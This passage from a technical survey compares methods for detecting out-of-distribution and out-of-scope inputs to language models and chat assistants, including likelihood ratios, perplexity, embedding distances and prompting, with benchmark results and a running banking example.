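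| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities from a base and a fine-tuned language model, reference set | 1.000, 20 Newsgroups → IMDB, Zhang and colleagues | 0.917, CLINC150, Zhang and colleagues |
| Classifier trained with outliers | Labelled classes, outliers, retraining | 0.977, 20 Newsgroups → ten collections, Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.975, small CLINC150, masked outliers, Kim and colleagues |

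The first three rows share a model and datasets, so their results are directly comparable. The next two share their datasets. The last row is the weakest evidence because its far-OOD figure comes from networks without pretraining and its near-OOD figure comes from masked outliers instead of collected ones. The table has no figure for a transformer trained on collected near-OOD requests because the previous section gives those results as error rates, not AUROCs.

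Mahalanobis distance's 18-point lead over kNN on near-OOD text in the table comes from the difference in datasets, since held-out news topics are much harder than CLINC150. When Gulati and colleagues ran both scores on half of the CLINC150 intents, kNN reached 0.979 and Mahalanobis 0.978.

### An order in which to try them

A developer should first collect a few hundred messages that the system ought to reject, most of them near-OOD, and keep them out of all training and tuning. Each method below is then worth keeping only if it beats the simpler ones on those messages by more than the results vary between training runs. Where to start depends on what is available:

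1. **Only the outputs of a trained classifier.** Use MSP if the provider returns probabilities. If it returns logits, compute energy as well, since it costs nothing extra and helped on most changes of topic.
2. **Reference text without labels.** Embed it with a frozen encoder and try kNN and the one-mean Mahalanobis distance. If these miss too much, change the encoder before changing the score. Frozen embeddings are likely to struggle with unsupported requests from the same domain.
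3. **Labelled classes and access to hidden states.** Compute Mahalanobis and kNN distances on the fine-tuned classifier's embeddings. Add a distance from the frozen encoder if text from other sources is also likely.
4. **A generative model fine-tuned on the reference text, and its base model.** Try the likelihood ratio, especially if there are no labels or only a few classes. It requires running both models on every input.
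5. **Real examples of what the system should reject.** Train a separate detector on them, and keep some topics out of its training data to see whether it catches kinds of request it has not seen.

The bank has labelled intents and its own classifier, so it can compute MSP immediately as a baseline and then move to the third step. The messages that staff answered by hand should go into the test set first, and only the rest should be used to train a detector.

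## Scoring an input by how likely a language model finds it

A generative language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can score a whole text without any class labels. A company with a million unsorted chat logs could fine-tune such a model on the logs and flag any new message to which the model assigns a low probability.

### Likelihood and perplexity

The likelihood of a text with T tokens is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn:

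p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1, …, x_(T−1))

These products quickly become tiny, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Perplexity averages that sum over the tokens and reverses the sign:

Perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) log p(x) )

If a model gives the four tokens of a message probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the likelihood is 1/64, the log-likelihood is −4.16 and the perplexity is 2.83. This perplexity means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. Four more tokens with the same probabilities would double the log-likelihood to −8.32 and leave the perplexity unchanged.

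Low likelihood seems a natural sign of unfamiliar text, because an OOD input is by definition improbable under p_ID, the distribution the reference examples come from. Fine-tuning a language model on these examples raises their likelihood and, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to one, lowers the likelihood of some other texts. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to estimate p_ID directly.

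### When unfamiliar text is more likely

The score can rank texts almost exactly backwards. Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.008 from Llama 2 7B with newsgroup messages as ID and film-review sentences as OOD. A difference in length is enough to cause this. For example, a 20-token film-review sentence with an average log-probability of −4 per token would total −80, while a 200-token newsgroup message with an average of −2.5 would total −500. The film review would score as more likely, even though the model predicts the newsgroup message better token by token. Results on the other OOD datasets fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.002 on short image captions and 0.020 on short MNLI sentence pairs, but 0.755 on long IMDB reviews.

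Perplexity removes the direct effect of length, but out-of-distribution inputs can still score as more likely than in-distribution inputs of the same length. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of house-number pictures of the same size. Held-out photographs averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and house numbers 2.39, where lower means more likely. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical photograph. This reversal appeared in three kinds of generative model and persisted throughout training, and averaging five models did not remove it. Images of a single colour were the most likely.

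Their explanation compares how widely the two datasets vary. If both have the same mean, the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data minus that of the familiar data is approximately, in one dimension,

½ · (log p)″ · (σ_OOD² − σ_ID²)

where (log p)″ is the second derivative of the model's log density at the mean. This is negative near a peak, so unfamiliar data that vary less get a higher likelihood. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance 4 that fits the familiar data exactly, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean and a variance of 1. The second derivative is −¼, so the unfamiliar data score higher by ½ × (−¼) × (1 − 4) = 0.375. Over 3,072 independent coordinates the gap would be 1,152. The house numbers do have roughly the same mean pixel values as the photographs and a smaller variance, and Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of either set by making its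 images greyer.

The derivation covers one restricted type of image model, so it does not directly explain what happens with text, but it shows more generally that the most probable inputs need not look like the training data. The closest equivalent in text is probably bland or highly predictable wording, which can have a low perplexity under almost any language model. Code may be one example. The PyPI page for the detection package *GeoOD* reports that, with maths problems as ID, perplexity detected code with an AUROC of 0.352 on Llama 3 8B and 0.150 on Mistral 7B. These are the developer's own figures for a method the package is meant to improve on, so they deserve some caution.

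A detector could also flag inputs with unusually high likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests such a method on images. The method failed when a model trained on faces was given small photographs of objects, because their likelihoods were so close to those of ordinary faces that no cutoff could reject the objects without also rejecting held-out faces.

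### The likelihood ratio

A better score follows from asking what the best possible detector would be if both distributions were known. Let p_in be the distribution of familiar texts and p_out that of unfamiliar ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the best detector flags a text when the ratio

S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

exceeds a cutoff c. To see why, compare it with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Some texts are flagged only by the ratio and others only by the rival, and the two groups have equal total probability under p_in. Every text in the ratio's group has a p_out of more than c times its p_in, while every text in the rival's group has at most c times. The ratio's group therefore has more probability under p_out, and the ratio catches more unfamiliar text. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so no other score can have a higher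 AUROC.

Nobody knows p_out, so a developer has to choose a stand-in. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that every possible string is equally probable among OOD inputs, in which case p_out is constant and only p_in matters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, which few customers send. Zhang and colleagues instead use the pretrained model as p_out, on the grounds that it has learned human language in general, and its fine-tuned version as p_in:

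log S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose the bank fine-tunes a generative model on its customers' messages and scores two texts:

| Text | Log-likelihood, base | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −120 | −95 | −25 |
| Unfamiliar | −80 | −84 | +4 |

The fine-tuned model gives the unfamiliar text a higher log-likelihood (−84) than the known text (−95), so likelihood alone ranks the two in the wrong order. The log ratios rank them correctly because fine-tuning made the known text much more probable and the unfamiliar text slightly less probable. Length and general predictability affect both models similarly, so most of their effect cancels in the ratio.

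Length still has some effect, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each token in familiar messages by 0.25, a 100-token message gets a log ratio of −25 and a four-token message gets −1. Very short requests therefore tend to fall near the boundary even when they are ordinary.

### Results on topics, intents and spam

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. A developer who does the same can store one full model and run it twice, with and without the additions. Since several methods are close to perfect on the far-OOD tests with 20 Newsgroups, the near-OOD tests are more informative. These are the results for Llama 2 7B without intent labels:

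| Dataset | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | FPR95, likelihood | FPR95, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 39.1% | 2.9% |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 53.8% | 38.4% |

Likelihood works much better here than on newsgroup messages, probably because all the inputs are short requests of similar length. The ratio does better than likelihood in every row, but on CLINC150 it still does worse than the Mahalanobis detector that uses the intent labels, which had an FPR95 of 9.2%.

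Earlier researchers had tried the same ratio with GPT-2 and found that it performed worse than a method based on contrastive training. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models, but Llama 2 13B scored 0.915 on CLINC150, about the same as the 7B model.

Spam is a harder test of the assumption that the base model resembles p_out. With only normal messages for fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B gave these AUROCs:

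| Messages | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| LingSpam emails | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio loses its advantage on the last two collections. Many spam texts contain deliberate misspellings, and the SpamAssassin emails include header data, so both models give these messages a low probability. A misspelled text with a log-probability of −200 under each model has a log ratio of 0, which is close to that of a short, ordinary message, so the ratio no longer shows that the text is unusual. The fine-tuned model's perplexity is therefore useful as a second score when a developer expects garbled or machine-formatted input. Fine-tuning the second model on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to at least 0.998 on all four collections.

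### Scoring the answer to a short question

A short question has little text from which to compute the ratio. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for maths, law and medicine, using general-knowledge questions as OOD inputs. They let the fine-tuned model answer each question, then computed the ratio for the question, the answer, both together, or the answer given the question. The last is the ratio for both together divided by the ratio for the question.

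The answer can expose a mismatch that the question hides. When the maths model received a yes-or-no question about whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave the final answer as 30. To another question it repeated one sentence over and over. The table gives the AUROC for the 7B models:

| ID → OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
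|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths → SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Maths → BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Law → SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law → BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Medicine → SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| Medicine → BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

Scoring only the question does worse than guessing for maths and law. This may be because developers often train assistants to predict answers but not questions, so fine-tuning does not necessarily make in-domain questions more probable.

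The answer-only ratio does best only for the law model, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistently the best. The ratio for the answer given the question does better for maths, and the ratio for the question alone does better for medicine. The advantage of the answer-only ratio is that its AUROC never fell below 0.5 with any of the 7B models, whereas each of the others fell below 0.5 at least once. A developer without OOD examples can't tell in advance which of the others will do so. Even so, the answer-only ratio's AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64 on the maths tests is too low for rejecting questions automatically, and the system has to generate an answer before it can decide whether to reject the question.

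A related method uses a ratio to decide whether an answer may reach the user. VALID draws an answer y from a general model L and compares its probability with that under a small guide model G, which has seen only in-domain text. It accepts the answer if

log₂ [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a cutoff, so longer answers get proportionally more room. If no answer passes after T attempts, the system abstains. The rule gives a guarantee, because L(y | x) can be at most 2^(kN) · G(y) for any accepted answer. The system therefore produces a particular answer with a probability of at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y), whatever the prompt. With k = 1, one attempt, 20 tokens and G(y) = 2^−100, the limit is 2^−80. A malicious prompt can raise L(y | x) but can't affect G(y). The guarantee covers each forbidden answer separately, not the total probability of all of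 them.

The limit is useful only if the guide gives forbidden answers a low probability and good answers a high one, which is hard when there is little in-domain text. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained guide and train it on both in-domain and out-of-domain answers. They report better rejection and tighter limits than VALID across eight data settings.

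### Perplexity and embedding distance in summaries and translations

For models that turn one text into another, the usual perplexity score measures how probable the model's own output is, given the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) compares this score with distances in embedding space, using a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles and an English–French translation model. The distance-based detector averages the hidden states of the final encoder layer for the input, or of the final decoder layer for the output, and computes a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean.

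They also computed a relative Mahalanobis distance by subtracting the squared distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to general web text, from the squared distance to the reference Gaussian. This is a likelihood ratio in embedding space, because a squared Mahalanobis distance equals −2 times the log density of a Gaussian, plus a constant. The difference is therefore 2 log(p_background / p_reference), plus a constant, and the background Gaussian takes the place of the base model.

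The distances below use output embeddings for summaries and input embeddings for translations, which generally worked better for each task:

| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Summaries: 38 other publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Summaries: Reddit posts | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Translation: information technology | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
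| Translation: medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Translation: law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |

Perplexity ranked the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as more familiar than the BBC ones. This may be partly because the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The model can assign a high probability to a stock sentence like this even though it is useless as a summary.

None of the scores detected legal text as OOD. Of all the test sets, legal text shared the largest proportion of its distinct words with the training data (48.8%), and the model translated it well, so it may not be OOD.

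Perplexity is more useful for predicting whether an output is good. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On BBC articles, τ between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256, compared with 0.053 for the relative distance of the output. On dialogues, τ for perplexity fell to 0.068. Perplexity therefore helps to rank outputs once a distance indicates that the input is similar to the training data.

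They therefore combined perplexity and distance by adding their percentile ranks. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 125, and one at the 80th and 20th scores 100, so the system would withhold the first before the second. Over all four rated datasets, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for distance and 0.415 for the sum. The system withheld summaries of Reddit posts and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the summaries of BBC and CNN articles until it was withholding about 30% of the total. This is better than refusing every OOD article, since the summariser can often write a usable summary of news from another publisher.

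### Scores over the whole output distribution

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually appears. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, use the model's full distribution over the vocabulary at each step. They first adapt the two familiar classifier scores by averaging them over the n tokens of the output:

MSP_avg(x) = (1/n) Σ_t max_i p_t(i)

E_avg(x) = −(1/n) Σ_t log Σ_i exp(z_t,i)

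Here p_t(i) and z_t,i are the probability and logit of vocabulary token i at step t. As with a classifier, 1 − MSP_avg is the OOD score.

MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distributions (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same MSP. RAINPROOF's first score instead measures how far each distribution is from uniform, using the Rényi divergence:

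D_α(p ‖ q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ_i p(i)^α / q(i)^(α−1)

The setting α controls how much the less probable tokens count. As α approaches 1, the score becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the two example distributions lie 0.78 and 0.45 from uniform. The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low values mark unfamiliar text. Its introduction treats distance from uniform as a sign of normality, but the method flags high values. A developer therefore has to check the direction on examples, which weakens the claim that the score needs no OOD data.

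The second score uses reference texts. It averages the next-token distributions over an output, does the same for each reference output, and takes the smallest divergence between the new average and any reference average. This is a nearest-neighbour score that uses vocabulary probabilities instead of hidden states. For example, a Spanish-to-English translation model given Catalan often copies Catalan words into its output, which would make the average distribution unusual.

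Darrin and colleagues tested translation models on closely related languages and on technical text, and a dialogue model on other kinds of conversation. The table gives AUROCs:

| Score | Related languages | Technical text | Other dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Token-averaged MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token-averaged energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Rényi, distance from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
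| Mahalanobis, with references | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rényi, nearest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Here too, a better detector of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily improve the output more. Darrin and colleagues set the cutoff to remove at most 20% of familiar inputs and measured the quality of the remaining translations by BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of overlap with a human translation. Likelihood detected unfamiliar inputs poorly but raised the average BLEU most, from 48.1 to 55.3. Token-averaged MSP detected them better but often removed inputs that had been translated well. Among the unfamiliar inputs it kept, the average fell from 30.8 to 26.7.

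Most of these models handle one language pair or one kind of conversation. The researchers also tested BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned model, on translation into English, with German as the OOD language. No score without references exceeded 0.59, while the nearest-reference score reached 0.71.

### What the scores require

The likelihood ratio needs the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its base model each give to every token of the input. A developer can't compute it for a customer's message if the provider returns probabilities only for the tokens its model generates. RAINPROOF needs only one model, but it needs the full distribution at every step. A list of the few most probable tokens isn't enough because RAINPROOF's divergences also use the tail. Token-averaged energy needs logits, and the distances that Ren and colleagues recommend need hidden states.

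The company with the unsorted chat logs should read a sample of them before fine-tuning. If customers often asked for things the company doesn't offer, fine-tuning will make those requests more likely under the model too, and they will score as familiar on the ratio.

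## Applying the classifier scores to instruction-tuned assistants

Suppose the bank replaces its intent classifier with an instruction-tuned model. The developers use a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation, to instruct the model to answer questions about accounts, cards and transfers and to decline everything else. The model replies to customers directly, without sorting their messages into intents. Most of the scores from earlier sections depend on something this setup lacks.

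### What each score becomes

MSP and energy need one logit per class, but an assistant's output layer has one logit per token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A developer with a list of intents can get a logit for each class by asking the model to write the intent's name. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* does this with LLaMA. The method puts each input into a short template that ends with a slot for the output, then takes the logit and probability of the first token of each class name. If "positive" splits into "posi" and "tive", for example, only "posi" counts. If two class names begin with the same token, one is renamed. MSP is the largest of these probabilities, and energy sums over these logits alone.

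The top class's probability depends on whether the softmax covers the whole vocabulary or just the class tokens. Suppose three intents have logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the exponentials of all other tokens' logits add up to 1,000. The top intent has a probability of 0.94 among the three intents, but 0.05 in the whole vocabulary. The whole-vocabulary probability also drops when the model is about to write something other than a class name, which could be a useful sign of unfamiliar input. But a model that has never learned the output format will write something else on every input.

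A developer without a list of intents can average MSP or energy over the reply's tokens, as in the previous section. But an assistant that obeys its system prompt may answer an out-of-scope question, such as one about flights, with a stock refusal. Each token of that refusal is highly probable, so the request would look in-distribution.

Mahalanobis and kNN distance need no output layer, but they do need reference examples. A classifier's training data can serve as these examples, but an assistant's pretraining data cover almost everything, and few developers publish them. The system prompt describes the scope only in words, which gives no mean or covariance. The bank has to collect reference messages, for example past messages that staff confirm are in scope. With only a few hundred messages, Mahalanobis distance needs covariance shrinkage, while kNN distance works unchanged.

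The chat template adds the system prompt and markers showing whose turn it is to each message, so the last token is the same marker for every input. Its hidden state still reflects all the text before it and can serve as an embedding. But reference messages and new messages must go through the same template, and any edit to the system prompt requires recomputing the reference embeddings.

Averaging over all tokens works badly here. In a generative model, the hidden states of the system prompt can't depend on the message that follows, so they are identical for every customer. With a 490-token prompt and a 10-token message, they make up 98% of the average. If the prompt's average and two messages' own averages are all perpendicular to each other and have the same norm, the two overall averages have a cosine similarity of about 0.9996. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the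 mean and rescaling by the variance, but only if all messages are equally long. A 20-token message makes up 4% of the average instead of 2%, so the score would partly depend on length. Averaging over only the message's tokens avoids both problems.

A developer who uses a model through an API can't read its hidden states or logits, and so can't compute energy scores or distances in the assistant's own embedding space. The developer can still compute distance scores by embedding messages with a separate encoder, because the reference set defines the scope. For developers who have the weights, scoring adds little computation. In timings from Li and colleagues' *SCOPE*, one pass through the base model took 9.6 milliseconds, and scoring added 1.4% for cosine distance and 3.6% for Mahalanobis distance.

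### Distance and confidence on LLaMA models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* is the broadest test of the adapted scores. It covers frozen LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, as well as a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The embedding is the last token's hidden state, and the reference set is the validation examples.

In the far-OOD tests, the ID data are SST-2 movie-review sentences or 20 Newsgroups messages, and the OOD data come from six or seven other datasets. In the near-OOD tests, the ID data are half of the intents in a single CLINC150 domain, banking or travel, and the other half are OOD. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five runs:

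| Model | Score | SST-2, far | 20 Newsgroups, far | Banking intents, near | Travel intents, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| | Cosine | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| | MSP | 0.905 | 0.441 | 0.720 | 0.584 |
| | Energy | 0.368 | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.637 |
| 65B, frozen | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| | Cosine | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.976 |
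| | MSP | 0.776 | 0.616 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| | Energy | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.826 | 0.755 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.958 | 0.980 |
| | Cosine | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| | MSP | 0.947 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.942 |
| | Energy | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.948 |

Distance scores on the frozen models detect far-OOD text almost perfectly at every model size. MSP and energy are erratic, and on newsgroup messages they are little better than guessing at best. According to the paper, this is because a model without fine-tuning often fails to write a class name, so the first-token probabilities carry little information.

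On unsupported intents, the frozen 13B and 30B models did only slightly better than the frozen 7B model, while the 65B model did clearly better. The paper calls only the 65B model's frozen results satisfactory, which is generous because cosine distance on that model still accepted 20% of unsupported requests when the cutoff was set to accept 95% of supported banking requests. At the same cutoff, the frozen 7B model accepted 59% of unsupported requests and the fine-tuned 7B model accepted 15%. A bank would therefore reject more unsupported requests by fine-tuning the 7B model than by using the frozen 65B model.

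The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the model to write the correct label after each input, computing the loss only on the label tokens. On SST-2, replacing the vocabulary output with an ordinary classification layer led to more overfitting and worse detection with every score. The fine-tuned model still acts as a classifier, writing labels such as "transfer" or "balance" rather than holding a conversation, so its results are more comparable to those for fine-tuned encoders than to results for assistants.

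Cosine distance also needed the fewest examples. Its AUROC was 0.905 with one training example per banking intent and 0.962 with five. Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.5 with one example per intent, because each example is then its own class mean, which leaves no variation to measure. With five, it scored 0.863.

A developer who compresses the model should retest the detector. Storing LLaMA-7B's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left the Mahalanobis AUROC on SST-2 almost unchanged (0.990), but storing them in 8 bits lowered it to 0.955.

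### Whether evenly spread embeddings explain the result

The same paper gives a geometric explanation for why cosine distance works well. Earlier researchers had found that BERT-type models' embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so the embeddings of any two sentences point in nearly the same direction. The paper measures this by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of sentences in a dataset. On CLINC150, the average was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, an angle of about 2 degrees, and 0.473 for LLaMA-7B, an angle of about 62 degrees. The paper calls the LLaMA embeddings isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, and concludes that directions in this space can separate familiar from unfamiliar text.

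LLaMA's embeddings are far more spread out than RoBERTa's, but the measurement doesn't show that they are isotropic, since the average for evenly spread vectors would be close to 0. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the paper's own results. Frozen RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone, still reached an AUROC of 0.998 with cosine distance on newsgroup messages, the same as LLaMA-7B. A narrow cone compresses the differences between similarities but need not change their order, and AUROC depends only on order. The cone does seem to have hurt detection on SST-2, where RoBERTa-large scored 0.919 with cosine distance and 0.971 with Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the shared component.

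On the frozen LLaMA models, cosine and Mahalanobis distance differ by at most about 0.02. Either distance works on these embeddings, but cosine is the safer choice when examples are scarce.

### A second comparison, with different winners

Li and colleagues ran the same four scores on frozen Llama-2-7B, the next generation of the model, and compared them with a supervised probe. They build the probe in three steps:

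1. At each layer ℓ, take the last token's hidden state z_ℓ(x) and fit a logistic regression that separates ID examples from a development set of OOD examples. Its score is S_ℓ(x) = σ(w_ℓᵀz_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute each layer's AUROC on development OOD examples that the regression did not see, and keep the layer with the highest.
3. Freeze that layer and its weights, then set the cutoff from ID examples alone (a conformal gate).

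A simpler variant has no fitted weights. It projects the hidden state onto the line from the ID mean to the OOD mean. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| MSP | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
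| Energy | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.418 |
| Direction between means | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Probe on a selected layer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The cosine and energy results for Banking77 can't both be right. Their AUROC (0.4180) and FPR95 (0.9974) are identical to four decimal places, although cosine uses the direction of a hidden state and energy sums exponentials of logits. The two scores differ in every other column. The most likely cause is a copying error, and the paper doesn't show which row is wrong, so neither Banking77 result is usable.

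The two comparisons agree that Mahalanobis distance is almost perfect on far-OOD text, but they disagree about the CLINC150 domains. In the LLaMA tests, both distances do much better than MSP and energy. On Llama 2 the order is reversed, and cosine distance on banking is barely better than guessing. A weaker model is unlikely to be the reason, because Llama-2-7B matched or slightly beat LLaMA-7B on both distance scores wherever the earlier paper compared the two models. The table in *SCOPE* lists the two domains but not which requests counted as OOD, so the tests may differ, as may the method of extracting class probabilities from a model with no classes. Until someone reruns both comparisons on the same split, the evidence that cosine distance is superior is limited to one set of experiments.

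The probe's lead also comes from an unequal comparison. OOD examples were used to train the probe and choose its layer, while the other four scores used none and were computed at the end of the model. The probe is in effect a detector trained on outliers, and like other such detectors it can do worse on kinds of outliers it was not trained on. When Li and colleagues trained it to separate 20 Newsgroups from a set of short questions and tested it on MNLI sentence pairs, its AUROC averaged 0.75 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Mahalanobis distance at the same layer reached 0.84 and kNN 0.80.

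The 0.958 on Banking77 also needs care, because the same kind of probe scores 0.45, below chance, in a later table that uses the split of Banking77 intents described in the first section. On that split, Mahalanobis distance scores 0.70 and kNN 0.60. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference between the probe's two scores. One possibility is that the probe in the first table trained on examples of the same unsupported intents it was tested on, while the probe in the second was tested on new ones. If so, the bank could expect 0.958 on the kinds of unsupported request it has already collected and 0.45 on others.

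Choosing a layer improves distance scores only slightly on this task. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.671 in the first table and 0.70 at the selected layer, but the comparison is rough because the splits may not match.

### Asking the model whether a request is in scope

A developer can also check whether a message is out-of-distribution by listing the supported tasks and asking the instruction-tuned model whether the message belongs to any of them. This needs no hidden states, logits or reference embeddings, so it works with any API.

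Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, ran an early test of this idea on ChatGPT. Their prompt described the model as an out-of-domain intent detector, listed the supported intents, and asked it to return one of them or the word "unknown". They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as supported and compared ChatGPT with UniNL, an encoder fine-tuned on the supported intents and scored by nearest neighbours. The table gives the share of unsupported requests that each one caught:

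| Dataset | Intents supported | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 25% | 39% | 93% |
| Banking77 | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Banking77 | 75% | 16% | 86% |
| CLINC150 | 25% | 58% | 77% |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 37% | 80% |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 33% | 84% |

The more intents the system supported, the more often ChatGPT matched an unsupported request to one of them. For example, when a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, which the system did not support, ChatGPT chose the intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer. With the number of unsupported intents fixed at 20, it caught 73% of unsupported requests when there were five supported intents and 32% when there were 40. Adding five sample messages for each intent raised these figures to 89% and 33%.

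In one test with 20 supported intents, GPT-4 classified more of the supported requests correctly than ChatGPT (87.5% against 74.8%) but caught almost the same share of unsupported ones (49.5% against 48.5%). ChatGPT also ignored the output format in about 8.5% of replies when the prompt listed all 150 CLINC150 intents. For example, it labelled a question about prime numbers "math", which was not on the list. A developer can fix unlisted labels by treating them as "unknown".

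These models date from 2023, and newer ones do better on easier tests. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave 20 open-weight models the role of 21 different assistants. Each system prompt set out the assistant's purpose, what it should and shouldn't answer, a fallback reply, and examples. The off-topic inputs were 3,351 exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering school and professional subjects. The valid requests were 50 per assistant, written by a language model and checked by three people. These are results in English for some of the models:

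| Model | Valid requests accepted | Exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |

Of the models in the table, only the largest Qwen does well at both declining exam questions and accepting legitimate requests, though the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen-3 also scored above 95% on both. Llama-3.1 8B answered three of every four exam questions it should have declined, and Mistral 24B refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests. Model size is a poor predictor of performance across families, since Qwen-3 8B refused far more exam questions than Llama-3.3 70B. The exam questions are all far-OOD. An exam question sent to an appointment-booking assistant is about as easy to detect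 as the chest-pain message sent to the bank, and a mortgage enquiry is much harder.

Out-of-scope messages are even harder to detect in real traffic. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) collected 6,492 messages from a deployed dialogue system and labelled them with 42 intents. A small classifier proposes the three most likely intents for a message, and Llama 3.1-8B then picks one of them or declares the message out of scope. Without fine-tuning, Llama caught 40% of the out-of-scope messages. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised this to 70%. About 51% of the messages it declared out of scope were actually out of scope, both before and after fine-tuning.

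The fine-tuning used no out-of-scope data. For each training message, the researchers made one example with the correct intent among three candidates, and another with that intent removed and "out of scope" as the correct answer. The bank could do the same with five messages per intent, as the researchers did. They got their best overall results on their own traffic by sending the language model only the messages that the classifier scored as unusual.

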